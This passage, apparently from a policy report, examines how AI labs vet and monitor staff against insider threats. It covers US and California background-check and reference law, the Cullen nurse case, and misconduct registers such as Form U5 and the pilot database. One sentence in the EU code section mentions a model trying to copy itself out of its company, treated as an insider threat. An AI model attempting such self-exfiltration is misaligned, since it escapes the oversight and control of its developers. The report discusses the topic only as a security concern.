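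Job advertisements give some idea of what these teams do. The Chinese business site Huxiu examined several in *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on Silicon Valley's rush to hire experts at catching insiders. Anthropic wanted an investigator who could follow up technical alerts, run cases from start to finish and conduct "sensitive interviews" with employees. OpenAI wanted at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance for a senior post, whereas in early 2024 it had asked for three years' experience for a more junior one. Both expected candidates to know tools that collect security logs, catch sensitive data leaving the company and profile each user's habits. OpenAI also advertised for an *Insider Risk Detection Engineer* to write the rules that trigger alerts and to investigate suspicious activity with the legal and HR departments.

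These jobs involve much the same work as the defence programmes, from pooling data to interviewing. The advertisements don't specify what standard of proof an investigator must meet, whether the employee sees the evidence, or how long the lab keeps the file. A later employer would need to know the first two before giving an investigation's result any weight.

Published commitments are vaguer still. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compares 12 companies' policies for managing severe AI risks, 11 of which cover the security of model weights. Those 11 don't necessarily protect the weights from staff. For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which METR included and Anthropic has since revised, did not require the company's security standard at the time to withstand sophisticated insiders. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires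 large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by people inside or outside the company, but lets them choose the measures.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Under the code, developers of the most capable models must set a security goal that takes insider threats into account. The listed measures include training in recognising and reporting insider threats, and background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably gain, access to read or alter unreleased weights. The code also counts a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider threat.

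Signatories must also report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models to the EU's AI Office, normally within five days. This is labs' closest equivalent to the defence contractor's duty to report, but the report covers the incident and the company's response. The AI Office does not keep a file on the employee for another lab to consult.

### What monitoring costs

People who know that their employer is watching may behave worse. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 200 American employees did tasks that gave them a chance to cheat. The half who were told that they were under electronic surveillance cheated more. Thiel and colleagues think that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker among people who felt that their employer treated them fairly. Cheating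 on a small task is very different from stealing model weights, so the experiment is weak evidence about spies and better evidence about ordinary carelessness and rule-bending, which are much more common.

Distrust could also deprive a lab of its best source of information, its own staff, who are less likely to talk to the security team if they think it reads their messages or punishes people who raise awkward questions.

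Baweja and colleagues warn that false alarms can damage people's jobs and reputations, and that operators tend to trust software even when it is wrong. They want humans to make the decisions and be able to explain them. A programme that combines HR files, login records and financial checks also creates a store of private information that could leak.

Security checks can extend into employees' private lives. Huxiu reports that the chief security officer of the security company Verkada advises companies with national-security work to check applicants' finances and social media, use polygraphs where necessary and keep checking employees' finances after they join. Huxiu also reports that OpenAI's security team, while investigating a leak, looked at the personal phones of three safety researchers and found that they had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside researcher. The messages,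 which might have shown whether the three had leaked anything, were gone. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and all of them deny leaking.

Defenders of monitoring reply that a lab can match it to each worker's access. Someone who can copy or alter the weights of an unreleased model might accept detailed logging, two-person approval and regular checks as part of the job, while a recruiter or a designer would face little more than ordinary IT security. Monitoring fewer people closely also makes false alarms easier to handle. If 50 people can reach the weights, a test that wrongly flags 5% will flag two or three innocent people, few enough for the lab to investigate each case carefully.

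The argument works well for weights, because a lab can count the people with access and could reduce their number. It works less well for training methods, because hundreds of researchers may need to know them and any of them can pass them on in conversation. To detect that, a lab would have to monitor the private lives of much of its staff, and it would probably still learn more from a colleague who overheard the conversation and was willing to report it.

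## Background checks: what a new employer can find out by itself

An insider threat team can read its own company's logs and interview its own staff, but not a rival's. A lab that wants to know how a candidate behaved in their last job usually starts by buying a background check from a screening company. The screening company mostly compares the candidate's claims with records from courts, universities and past employers. This works well for catching an invented degree but poorly for finding out about conduct that only the last employer knows of.

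### What an ordinary check covers

For a technology job in the United States, the screening company usually begins by looking up the candidate's Social Security number. The names and addresses linked to the number suggest which courts to search. They also show that such a person exists, but not that the number belongs to the person in the video interview. The employer separately has until three business days after the job starts to inspect documents that prove the right to work, but these documents don't show how someone treats confidential files.

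Private employers have no general access to the FBI's criminal database, so screening companies search county and federal courts instead. They can miss cases abroad or in counties they didn't search. The main federal law on background reports, the *Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Federal Trade Commission edition, 2018), generally keeps arrests and lawsuits out of a report after seven years. The limit doesn't apply to jobs that pay $75,000 or more, which must include nearly all technical jobs at a frontier lab, and it never applies to convictions. According to Recording Law's *California Background Check Laws (2026 Guide)* (2026), California also has a seven-year limit on reporting convictions, regardless of pay.

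Universities confirm degrees, and past employers confirm job titles and dates. Sanctions screening compares the candidate's name with government lists of people and organisations that Americans may not deal with. An undetected spy is unlikely to be listed, and a candidate with a common name may match a stranger who is. Credit reports might reveal debts that make a person easier to bribe, but California employers can generally use them only for certain senior or sensitive jobs, according to Root & Rebound's *If the employer uses a private company to run a background check*.

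A search of public online activity can turn up things that official records don't contain, such as a second job. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whom the Justice Department charged in March 2024, had pitched his own company to investors in China. In *Written Testimony* to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Lyons (2026) says Ding openly advertised the designs he had stolen as the company's advantage. A recruiter who searched in Chinese might have found the company, though probably not the theft, and most people who copy files don't advertise it.

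### Notice, consent and a chance to reply

Before an employer buys a report on a candidate from a screening company, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to tell the candidate, in a written document that contains nothing else, that it may obtain one. The candidate must also agree in writing. If the employer intends to reject the candidate even partly because of the report, the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* requires it to first provide a copy and a description of the candidate's rights. The candidate can then point out errors, such as a conviction that belongs to somebody else.

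The Act defines a "consumer reporting agency" to include not just commercial screening companies but anyone who regularly assembles information about people in order to supply consumer reports to others, whether for fees or "on a cooperative nonprofit basis". If several labs set up a shared register of breaches, its operator would probably meet that definition, and the people listed in it would then have the same rights. But a former employer that describes only its own dealings with a worker is not supplying a consumer report, so the Act does not stop it from telling the next lab what happened.

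California's Fair Chance Act generally requires employers to make a conditional job offer before they check for convictions. Before withdrawing the offer, a lab must consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and how it relates to the job, and give the candidate time to respond. A conviction for stealing trade secrets is plainly relevant to work with model weights, so the law would delay a lab's decision more than change it. The delay still matters when researchers change jobs over a weekend. To be safe, a lab would have to withhold access until the check came back.

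The second law, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, covers reports on a person's character, reputation and way of life. Federal law limits its own category of "investigative" reports to information from interviews with people who know the candidate. According to *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), the law firm Seyfarth's guide for employers, California's category covers information from any source, and a violation can cost $10,000 even if the candidate suffered no loss. The employer has to disclose the nature and scope of the investigation and name the agency doing it. It must also provide a box the candidate can tick to receive a copy, which is due within three business days of the employer getting the report, according to the text of the law on FindLaw.

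The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors in hiring. It makes an exception for employers investigating a theft who reasonably suspect a particular employee, so the lab that lost the files might be able to test someone. But the Act also forbids the next lab to ask about the results. This is a small loss to security, because polygraphs flag many innocent people.

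### The dispute over foreign-influence checks

Lyons, a former CIA officer, co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies and universities resist economic espionage. He wants technology companies to check whether a foreign state has a hold over their employees, for instance through a second salary from an institute with military ties. He told the senators that a company currently has no way to know about such a salary when it hires someone. He argued that California's law in effect prevents these checks because it lets candidates see the results, and a candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment of themselves. He asked Congress to override the law.

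He has a point about the tick-box, because a report might reveal a confidential source or show a foreign intelligence service which of its front organisations investigators had identified. Federal law requires the employer to hand over the report only if it intends to act against the candidate. California's law also lets a candidate who gets the job have a copy, so a spy who passed the check could learn what the investigators had missed.

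But "prevents" overstates the effect of the law, which requires notice and consent and applies mainly to outside agencies. An older text of the code on Justia does not cover employers' own background investigations, except where they collect public records such as arrests and lawsuits. A lab with its own counterintelligence staff could therefore research a candidate's foreign ties and keep its notes private, as long as it gave the candidate copies of any court records. Anthropic and OpenAI have been hiring such staff for two years. A start-up with 40 employees has not, and the law probably does deter it from hiring a specialist to do the same research.

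Overriding California's law would not entirely solve the start-up's problem, either. The federal Act would still require the start-up to show a candidate an agency's report before rejecting them because of that report. The Act has an exception for national security investigations, but only government agencies can use it.

California also drops its notice and copy requirements when an employer commissions a report because it suspects the person of wrongdoing, although Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) notes that some duties around rejection or dismissal still apply. This exception mostly helps a lab investigating its own staff. It might also help a lab that has heard something specific about an applicant, but it doesn't cover routine checks of every applicant, because those begin without suspicion.

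The argument for showing candidates their reports is that reports contain mistakes, which often only the candidate can spot. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1786* lists fairness, privacy and the rapid growth of identity theft among the California legislature's reasons for the law. The cover of a report must warn that its accuracy is not guaranteed and that bad entries may result from identity theft, according to Root & Rebound's *Since employers are allowed to run background checks on me*. Foreign-influence checks are probably more prone to error than court searches, because many people share a name once it is transliterated from Chinese, and having a cousin in a state company is not misconduct. Spies are rare among applicants, so even if a check were fairly accurate, most of the people it flagged would be innocent. A researcher wrongly rejected by three or four labs would have few others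 to apply to.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) suggests two compromises. Congress could override only the state's procedural requirements, and only for defined sensitive jobs. Alternatively, the federal government could keep the sensitive information to itself and send the lab a recommendation about access. A June 2026 presidential memorandum directed the government to help AI companies with vetting. The second option would protect sources best, but a candidate who lost a job because of a secret recommendation could not correct it. Any such scheme would need someone independent of the lab to hear the candidate's side. There is little security reason to withhold ordinary court and employment records from the candidate.

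### Applicants under false names

An applicant with a stolen identity can pass nearly all of these checks, because the records belong to a real person with a clean history. US officials say North Korea has used this method to place thousands of IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies, mainly to earn money for the state. Accomplices in the United States receive the company laptops and keep them running at home, so the workers seem to be logging in from there. In July 2025 a federal court sentenced an Arizona woman to more than eight years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at over 300 American companies.

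KnowBe4, a Florida security firm that trains other companies' staff to recognise scams, announced in July 2024 that it had been tricked into hiring a North Korean as a software engineer. The applicant had done four video interviews, and the background check found no problems because he was using a real American's identity. His photograph was a stock picture altered with AI. KnowBe4 noticed the deception only when the new employee's laptop began loading malware.

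Constantin reports that before its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors in a securities filing that it had been, and expected to remain, a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities". It also warned that states and competitors could put pressure on staff after they joined. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets personnel strictly. The quoted warning doesn't include how many applicants used false identities, who sent them or whether any were hired.

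The best defence against a false identity is to meet the candidate, inspect their documents in person, and check that the person who starts work is the one who was interviewed. A famous researcher could hardly use a false name, because many people at the new lab would already know them. The risk is greater with junior engineers, remote staff and contractors. A false name would also defeat any record of past breaches, because someone dismissed under one name could apply under another. If the identity was stolen, its owner might find someone else's dismissal in their own employment history, which is another reason to let candidates see their reports.

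### Britain's published standards

American law mostly governs how to check people fairly and offers little guidance on how thoroughly a private lab should do it. British public bodies give employers more direction. NPSA publishes pre-employment screening guidance that private companies can use, and advises them to match the depth of the checks to the risks of the role. The government's Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which applies to civil servants and many contractors, covers identity, right to work, recent employment history and "unspent" convictions, which the law does not yet let a person withhold. A separate British Standard, BS 7858, covers screening for jobs in secure environments.

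A private AI lab in London doesn't generally have to follow any of these, but a published standard would let the lab, its customers and its rivals know what "screened" means. In the United States, outsiders have to ask companies how they screen people. In April 2026 senators wrote to nine AI and technology companies about their protections against Chinese espionage. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that the senators asked how the companies vet and monitor people with privileged access. In the letter published by Senator Banks's office (2026), they also asked which roles each company considered most sensitive and what screening it used for them.

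Just Security proposes three levels of vetting that labs could adopt. For most employees, labs would check only immigration status and government lists. People who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would get a closer review, which would include their foreign contacts. The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would get the most rigorous review. This vetting could still miss someone who had broken the rules at another lab but had no suspicious foreign ties.

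### A candidate dismissed last month for copying code

Suppose an engineer at one lab copies part of its training code to a personal drive. The lab notices, recovers the drive and dismisses the engineer, but doesn't call the police or sue. A month later the engineer applies to a second lab under their real name, with an accurate CV. The second lab runs every check it lawfully can.

| Check | Result | Does it reveal the copying? |
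|---|---|---|
| Identity | The name, number and face match | No |
| Right to work | Valid documents | No |
| Criminal record | No charge, so no entry | No |
| Degrees | Genuine | No |
| Past employment | Correct title and dates; the job ended last month | Only if the old lab gives the reason |
| Sanctions lists | No match | No |
| Public online activity | A profile that mentions a career break | No, unless someone has posted about it |
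| Lie detector | The lab may not ask for one | No |

The second lab can also ask the engineer why they left. An honest answer would settle the matter, and a written lie would give the lab grounds for dismissal if it found out. But the engineer knows that the old lab has kept quiet so far, and a one-month gap between jobs looks like a holiday, so they may risk lying.

The result would be different if the old lab had sued, as xAI did over Xuechen Li. A search of the right court would find the case, and Justia's *2011 California Code* (2011) allows agencies to report suits for seven years from filing. A criminal case would be even easier to find. A jury has since convicted Ding on 14 counts of economic espionage and trade secret theft, and any competent check would now show it. The same check in February 2024, a month before the charges became public, would have found nothing. Such cases are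 also uncommon. According to Lyons, the Justice Department brings ten to twenty a year under the Economic Espionage Act. If the old lab sued a week after the second lab's check, the second lab would learn of it only from the news or by checking again.

Otherwise, the information has to come from the old lab. The lab could describe what it saw in its own logs without its account becoming a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It would need more care with a report by an outside investigator. The Act exempts reports on suspected misconduct from its usual rules only if they are shared with no one except the employer, its agents, government bodies and certain regulators, or as the law requires, so giving one to a rival lab could forfeit the exemption. A phone call from one security chief to another would avoid that problem, but the old lab would have to be willing to make it.

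## References: why former employers disclose so little

The second lab could ask the first why it dismissed the engineer. Many American employers would confirm only the job title and dates of employment. Lawyers call this a "name, rank and serial number" policy, after the details a prisoner of war has to give. *Is A Job Reference Really a Reference?* (Elder and Gerdes, 2007) explains that employers' own lawyers often recommend it because a former employee might sue over anything more. Yet American law protects honest references fairly well. In a 1998 survey cited in *ADR Encourages Accurate and Timely Employment References in an Increasingly Violent Workplace* (Loveland, Jasperson and colleagues), 45% of respondents said they gave no references.

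### What a former employer may say

An employer defames a former worker if it tells a recruiter something false that damages the worker's reputation. Truth is a complete defence, but the employer may have to prove it at trial. Courts therefore give employers a "qualified privilege", which protects a reference even if it turns out to be wrong. The employer loses that protection if it lied, did not care whether the statement was true, or told people who had no need to know.

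California has codified the privilege in *Civil Code section 47*, as published by Public.Law. An employer may describe an applicant's job performance or qualifications to a company it reasonably believes is considering hiring them. The company must have asked, and the employer must have credible evidence and speak without malice. The employer may also say whether it would rehire the person. In *Noel v. River Hills Wilsons*, a 2003 California case that Elder and Gerdes describe, an employer that carelessly gave out incorrect information was not liable because its mistake was neither intentional nor reckless.

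The lab in the example has logs and a recovered drive, so it could probably say safely that the engineer copied training code to a personal device. Adding that the engineer meant to sell the code would be riskier. The privilege also doesn't cover statements about an applicant's legally protected speech and activities, which matters to anyone who lost a job after reporting a safety problem.

California also punishes employers who block a former worker's next job by misrepresentation. Justia's *Labor Code Section 1050-1057* (2010) makes this a misdemeanour and lets the worker claim three times their losses. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) still lists both penalties. An employer may truthfully explain why someone left if it receives a "special request". But volunteering the explanation is itself prima facie evidence of a violation, so a court can find against the employer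 unless it produces evidence to the contrary. A hint or coded signal that conveys something different from the words of the reference is also prima facie evidence of a violation. A security chief therefore takes a bigger legal risk by ringing a rival unprompted than by answering its question, so the hiring lab needs to ask.

### Why praise can be riskier than silence

In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), a 13-year-old girl said that her school's vice-principal had sexually assaulted her. Officials at his former school districts had praised him in letters of recommendation, although they had allegedly known of earlier complaints of sexual misconduct. One district recommended him "without reservation" even though it had allegedly forced him to resign. The Supreme Court of California ruled that the girl could sue the districts for misrepresentation, but it did not decide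 whether her allegations were true.

Under this narrow ruling, the writer of a reference owes outsiders a duty not to mislead only where a misleading reference would create a substantial, foreseeable risk of physical injury. The court also said that the districts could have avoided liability either by disclosing everything relevant or by confirming only basic details. The second option is the kind of minimal reference that the districts had warned employers would turn to if they faced liability.

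Another example is Allstate, an American insurer, which fired Paul Calden after he threatened to kill coworkers and brought a pistol to the office, according to Loveland and colleagues. Allstate then ignored its own policy against giving references and wrote to another insurer that he had resigned in a restructuring. The second insurer hired him and later fired him, and he came back and shot five of his former supervisors. Survivors and victims' families sued Allstate, which settled. If Allstate had confirmed only his dates of employment, it would probably have owed them nothing.

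Most harm from a breach at an AI lab would be financial, and the law is even weaker on financial harm. Mondaq's *Employee References* describes a 1998 Illinois case in which the chairman of the Chicago Board of Trade praised a trader without mentioning that a regulator had barred him from trading. The trader lost his new employer $5 million within two days, and the court rejected the employer's claims against the chairman. California courts need not follow Illinois, and a lab might still sue a rival for fraud if the rival had deliberately deceived it. But neither case requires a lab to disclose a breach if it says nothing about the worker.

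The hiring employer can also be liable, for negligent hiring, if it fails to take reasonable care over whom it hires and the new employee injures someone. The same company may therefore press other employers for details about its applicants while refusing to give any about its own former staff.

### Britain's duty of care

British law puts more responsibility on an employer that chooses to speak. In *Spring (A.P.) v Guardian Assurance Plc and Others* (1994), the House of Lords heard the case of an insurance salesman whose former employer had called him "a man of little or no integrity" in a reference. Three insurers turned him down after receiving it. The trial judge found that he had been incompetent, not dishonest, in the sale cited in the reference. His accusers had believed what they said but had not investigated it properly.

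The privilege would have defeated a defamation claim because nobody had acted with malice, but the Lords ruled by four to one that he could claim for negligence. According to XpertHR's *Negligence*, an employer must take reasonable care both in writing a reference and in gathering the information behind it. A California court following *Noel* would probably have protected the same honest but careless reference.

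British employers generally don't have to give references, though finance is an important exception. A lab in London can therefore avoid the duty of care by confirming only dates. If it wants to warn another lab, it should investigate first. But English courts allow an employer to mention an unfinished investigation if it does so fairly, so the lab could report what it found in its logs, how the engineer responded and which questions remained open.

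### What the former employer stands to gain

Even with strong legal protection, a former employer, including a lab that has caught someone in a breach, has little reason to be candid. Verkerke points out in *Legal Regulation of Employment Reference Practices* that the employer giving the reference takes the legal risk while the employer receiving it gets the benefit.

| What the old lab does | Its gain | Its risk | What the next lab learns |
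|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an honest warning | None directly | A lawsuit, even if the lab would win | What happened |
| Confirms title and dates | None, but it takes no effort | Almost none | Nothing about the breach |
| Praises the worker and omits the breach | An easier departure | A misrepresentation claim, mainly if someone is physically hurt | Something misleading |
| Agrees to a quiet resignation | The worker leaves without a public dispute | Little, if the lab keeps its promises | Nothing about the breach |

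Some of these risks are different for AI labs. Loveland and colleagues put the cost of successfully defending a defamation suit at $20,000 in the simplest cases and $80,000 or more at trial. Those figures are over 20 years old, but a frontier lab could easily afford even several times as much. Damages might be a greater concern, because a researcher who lost a multimillion-dollar offer could claim far more than an office clerk. A lawsuit could also force the lab to reveal how its security failed.

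Competition also makes warnings harder to trust, because a lab that has just lost a star researcher has a motive to spoil the rival's hire. OpenAI, for example, dismissed Thinking Machines' accusation against Barret Zoph. The same motive would make it easy for the researcher's lawyer to argue that a warning was malicious. But a handful of labs that constantly hire from each other could all gain by exchanging honest references, since each is sometimes the hiring lab. That would require every lab to expect the others to do the same.

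A quiet exit is tempting because it suits both the employer and the worker. In an example Verkerke bases partly on real cases, a school principal decides that a sexual misconduct complaint against a teacher is credible. The teacher agrees to resign, the principal promises not to mention the complaint, and the teacher soon finds another job with children. Similarly, an engineer caught copying code might return the files and give up any claim for unfair treatment if the lab promises to tell future employers only the dates of employment. The lab would avoid telling investors that its code was taken, and the engineer would keep a clean record.

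A lab's promise to limit what it tells other employers about a former worker can bind it even if its managers later change their minds. The privilege in section 47(c) is a defence against defamation claims, so it probably wouldn't excuse a lab that broke a contract by answering a rival's question. OpenAI's former non-disparagement terms, by contrast, restricted what departing staff could say about the company. A lab could reserve the right to answer direct questions about security breaches, but a worker with a strong legal claim against it might refuse to sign an agreement with that exception.

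### Whether immunity laws made employers more candid

From the early 1990s, American states passed laws to encourage references by protecting employers who give them. Elder and Gerdes counted 40 states with such laws in September 2006. Most of the laws presume that the employer acted in good faith, so the worker has to prove that it lied or was reckless. Twelve states required "clear and convincing" proof, a higher standard than is usual in civil cases. According to SHRM's *Can Employers Give a Bad Reference for a Former Employee?*, Hawaii protects nearly any job-related information given in good faith, while Arkansas requires the worker's written consent.

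These laws seem to have had little effect. *Job Reference Immunity Statutes* (Cooper, 2001) judged them "of little use" and found that minimal references were still standard practice. Elder and Gerdes found "no conclusive evidence" that the laws had made employers significantly more willing to talk. According to Business Management Daily's *How does the Texas job reference law affect what I can*, most Texas employers still had neutral reference policies ten years after the state's law took effect, and no court had yet interpreted the law.

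This evidence is old and not very rigorous. It comes mostly from legal reviews and surveys, and a proper test would compare references in similar states with and without the laws. Still, one would expect the laws to have only a small effect, because they largely restated a privilege that employers already had and left employers to pay for their own defence. Only Arizona and Ohio made the loser of a lawsuit pay the winner's legal fees, which doesn't help much if the loser has no money.

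Researchers disagree about how much legal risk references posed to employers. Elder and Gerdes cite a 1992 study which found that employers' exposure to defamation claims had fallen over the previous 20 years. Loveland and colleagues quote a management textbook that says workers won 70% of lawsuits over bad references, with an average award above $500,000. Verkerke notes that employers tend to settle the cases they might lose, so court records give a distorted picture and neither source resolves the disagreement. But a lawyer who has read the textbook's figures will probably advise employers to say nothing.

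Employers could be required, rather than encouraged, to be candid. Verkerke is wary of a general duty to disclose, partly because of what he calls "scarring", where a bad signal leads employers to reject someone who would do the job well. He argues that partial disclosure, such as a bare report that someone was dismissed, can be worse than none. He is more open to targeted reporting for high-risk occupations, where one bad hire can do enormous damage. By that reasoning, compulsory references make more sense for the few people who can copy or alter model weights than for the rest of a lab's staff.

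### Calls between people who know each other

Elder and Gerdes cite some evidence that employers regularly exchange information informally, whatever their lawyers advise. AI researchers often have former colleagues at several labs, so a hiring manager can usually find someone who worked with a candidate. If the candidate still works at the other lab, calling a friend there also avoids a formal request to human resources, which would reveal that the candidate is planning to leave.

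A call to a friend at the old lab may be the only way to learn about a breach that the lab never made public. But the candidate may not know about the call, and so can't correct a mistake or explain what happened, as they could with a screening company's report. The friend may also be repeating a rumour, which California's protection for references might not cover because it applies to employers who have credible evidence. An engineer who kept raising safety concerns could lose an offer because a former manager described them as difficult.

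The hiring lab could remove much of the unfairness by telling the candidate what it had heard and asking for a response, without naming the source. Minnesota and Missouri already require employers to send the worker a copy of a written reference, according to Elder and Gerdes, who note that this encourages accuracy but may make employers less frank.

### Charles Cullen and New Jersey's law

Charles Cullen was a nurse who killed patients at several hospitals in New Jersey and Pennsylvania until his arrest in 2003. *This Could Be You*, an article for nurses on the law that followed, reports that he claims to have killed at least 40 people and was convicted of killing 29. CBS News' *Did Hospitals 'See No Evil'?* reports that he worked at ten institutions over 16 years, and that at seven of them he was under investigation, fired or forced to resign. One reprimanded him for contaminating an intravenous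 bag with insulin, and another suspended him for stockpiling lethal drugs. New Jersey's attorney general said hospitals kept quiet because they feared lawsuits.

Cullen's last employer, Somerset Medical Center in New Jersey, contacted earlier employers and learned only his dates of employment, according to *Case of the killer nurse reveals new hire obstacles*. He had just left St. Luke's Hospital in Pennsylvania, which had investigated him for mishandling medicines and told him to resign or be fired, ABC7 Chicago's *Families settle serial killer nurse lawsuit* reports. He then killed 13 patients at Somerset.

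St. Luke's had warned some hospitals not to hire Cullen. *Judge says families can sue Pa. hospital* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2007) reports that a judge allowed victims' families to sue St. Luke's for failing to give Somerset the same warning. An informal warning protects only the employers who happen to receive it. St. Luke's and four New Jersey hospitals, including Somerset, later settled with the families.

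The hospitals argued that they had no legal duty to contact his future employers and no obvious way to do so. "What do we do, take out an ad in the paper?" a lawyer for one of them asked, according to The Daily Record (2004). That objection is reasonable, since an employer often doesn't know where a former worker has applied. But it doesn't explain why a hospital would give only employment dates when another hospital calls to ask.

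Better references would not have fully solved the problem, because several hospitals had never established what Cullen was doing. *The Paradox of the Three Wise Monkeys* (Jackson and Gayle, 2024) blames poor investigations as well as limited vetting. Somerset waited more than three months after a suspicious death before calling the police.

New Jersey responded in 2005 with the *Health Care Professional Responsibility and Reporting Enhancement Act*, often called the Cullen Law. Hospitals and other health care employers must notify a state agency within seven days if they dismiss or suspend a professional for incompetence or misconduct that affects patients. They must also report anyone who resigns while under review, or after the employer has said it plans a review, so resigning no longer keeps the matter private. Employers must keep disciplinary records for seven years, and those who report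 in good faith are immune from civil damages. Jackson and Gayle note that the law also requires employers to give and obtain meaningful information about job candidates.

Under the law, conduct such as lateness or insubordination is not reportable if it doesn't affect patient care. Employers must usually give the worker a copy of the report, but this rule doesn't cover people who resign while under review. That gap is odd, because the investigation into them may be unfinished and they have the most need to reply.

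The reports can work as intended. The New Jersey Division of Consumer Affairs described a case in which a home care agency dismissed a nurse after a video appeared to show her abusing a patient. The agency reported the dismissal, and the state nursing board revoked her licence. This case doesn't show how many others employers still hide. In *Does NJ do enough to protect hospital patients?* (Kane, 2025), Steven Marcus, the toxicologist who first reported Cullen to state officials, said another Cullen could "absolutely" be at work in the state now.

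A similar law for AI labs could include the seven-day deadline, the immunity and the rule on resignations, but it couldn't rely on licensing. A New Jersey nurse who loses her licence can't legally work as a nurse at any hospital in the state, whether or not the next hospital asks for a reference. AI researchers don't need a licence, so a report about one would reach the next lab only if someone had a duty to pass it on.

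## Professions where misconduct records follow the worker

An American brokerage that dismisses a broker has to tell a regulator why the broker left, and the next employer can read its answer. British banks, American hospitals and airlines have similar duties, and American police forces have a looser arrangement. Nuclear plants also share access records, under separate programmes. Researchers have used the brokers' and police officers' records to study whether people who break the rules at one employer do it again at the next.

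### Form U5 and BrokerCheck

FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body that registers and disciplines American brokers under government supervision. When a broker leaves a firm for any reason, the firm must file FINRA's *Form U5* within 30 days. It must state why the broker left and give the broker a copy. If the firm later learns of something reportable, it must amend the form, according to FINRA's *Accessing Form U5 in FinPro* (2025).

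When a broker leaves, the firm must disclose the reason, whether the broker was under internal review for fraud or similar misconduct, and whether they left after allegations of it. FINRA's *Regulatory Events Reporting* reminds firms that giving a reason for the departure doesn't excuse them from answering the other questions, so a firm that agrees to call a resignation voluntary must still disclose the investigation behind it.

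Regulators and brokerages can search the resulting records, and the public can see many of them on a free website, BrokerCheck. FINRA used to hold back a firm's account of a departure for 15 days so that the broker could comment first. In 2016 it cut the wait to three business days (InvestmentNews, *BrokerCheck to post firings in three days instead of 15*, 2016). A broker can still comment, either on their own registration form or by writing to FINRA (rule notice on Justia, 2015).

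FINRA advises brokers to check the form and tell the old firm about any mistakes. The firm can change its stated reason for the departure only under conditions set out in FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 09-23* (2009). If the firm refuses, the broker can ask arbitrators to order the entry removed, which the industry calls expungement.

### Banks, hospitals, airlines and police

British financial regulators rely on compulsory references instead of a public record of each departure. Former employers must supply these "regulatory references", and a regulator prescribes their content. Before a firm fills a senior post, or a job in which someone could seriously harm customers or the firm, it must seek references from the candidate's employers over the past six years. The rules took effect for banks and large insurers in March 2017 and for most other financial firms in December 2019.

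A former employer that is itself a regulated firm must answer on a standard template. It must disclose breaches of the regulators' conduct rules that led to disciplinary action, any finding that the person was not fit for the role, and anything else relevant to their fitness. The six-year limit doesn't apply to serious misconduct. If the old firm later learns something that would have changed the reference significantly, it must send the new employer a correction. This duty ends six years after the person left.

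The old firm must not sign any agreement that limits what it can disclose in the reference, so it can't offer silence in return for a resignation. It doesn't have to report unverified suspicions. The rules don't entitle the worker to see the reference, although the firm may have to hear their side before it includes a criticism. Hearing the worker's side fits the duty of care that British law already places on anyone who writes a reference.

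The National Practitioner Data Bank, which the US government opened in 1990, collects reports on doctors and other clinicians. Insurers report malpractice payments, and state boards report action against licences. A hospital must report a doctor or dentist if it restricts their right to treat patients there for more than 30 days over competence or conduct. It must also report one who gives up that right while under investigation, or in return for the hospital not investigating. Hospitals may choose whether to report other clinicians, such as nurses.

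Hospitals must search the data bank when a doctor applies to practise there, and every two years afterwards. If a hospital fails to search and a patient sues, the hospital is legally presumed to have known what the data bank contained. This gives the hiring hospital a financial reason to check, whereas Form U5 and the British rules mostly put pressure on the old employer to disclose.

In 2010 Congress ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to create the Pilot Records Database, after Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people. The captain had failed several flying tests before Colgan hired him and had told the airline about only one. Airlines already had to request a pilot's records from previous employers, but they didn't automatically receive records of failed government flying tests. The database was meant to hold both kinds of record. Airlines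 did not have to rely fully on it until September 2024.

The National Decertification Index lists police officers whose states have revoked the certificates that most states require for police work. State agencies contribute records voluntarily. In *The Wandering Officer*, Grunwald and Rappaport describe the index's coverage as poor, partly because some states saw contributing as a drain on resources.

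| System | Who reports, and what | Who can see it | How long it lasts | How the worker can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form U5 and BrokerCheck | Brokerages: every departure, the reason, and related allegations or reviews | Regulators and brokerages; the public sees much of it | BrokerCheck generally shows ten years | Add a comment, ask the firm to amend, or seek erasure through arbitration |
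| UK regulatory reference | Former employers, when a hiring firm asks: conduct breaches and findings on fitness | The hiring firm | Six years; no limit for serious misconduct | Challenge the old firm, in court if necessary |
| National Practitioner Data Bank | Hospitals, insurers and state boards: restricted privileges, malpractice payments, action on licences | Hospitals, state boards and some other health bodies, but not the public | Permanently | Add a statement, dispute the report with its author, then ask the federal health department to review it |
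| Pilot Records Database | Airlines, some other operators and the FAA: tests, training, drug and alcohol violations, final discipline, departures | Operators considering the pilot, with the pilot's consent | For the pilot's life | Dispute the entry with whoever reported it |
| National Decertification Index | State agencies, voluntarily: revoked police certificates | Police forces and state agencies | No fixed limit | Appeal against the state's decision |

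The systems record different things. A revoked certificate is the outcome of a formal process, while a Form U5 may contain one firm's untested account. Some entries don't concern misconduct. A pilot who fails a test has broken no rule, and an insurer may settle a malpractice claim because fighting it would cost more.

### Financial advisers who find another job

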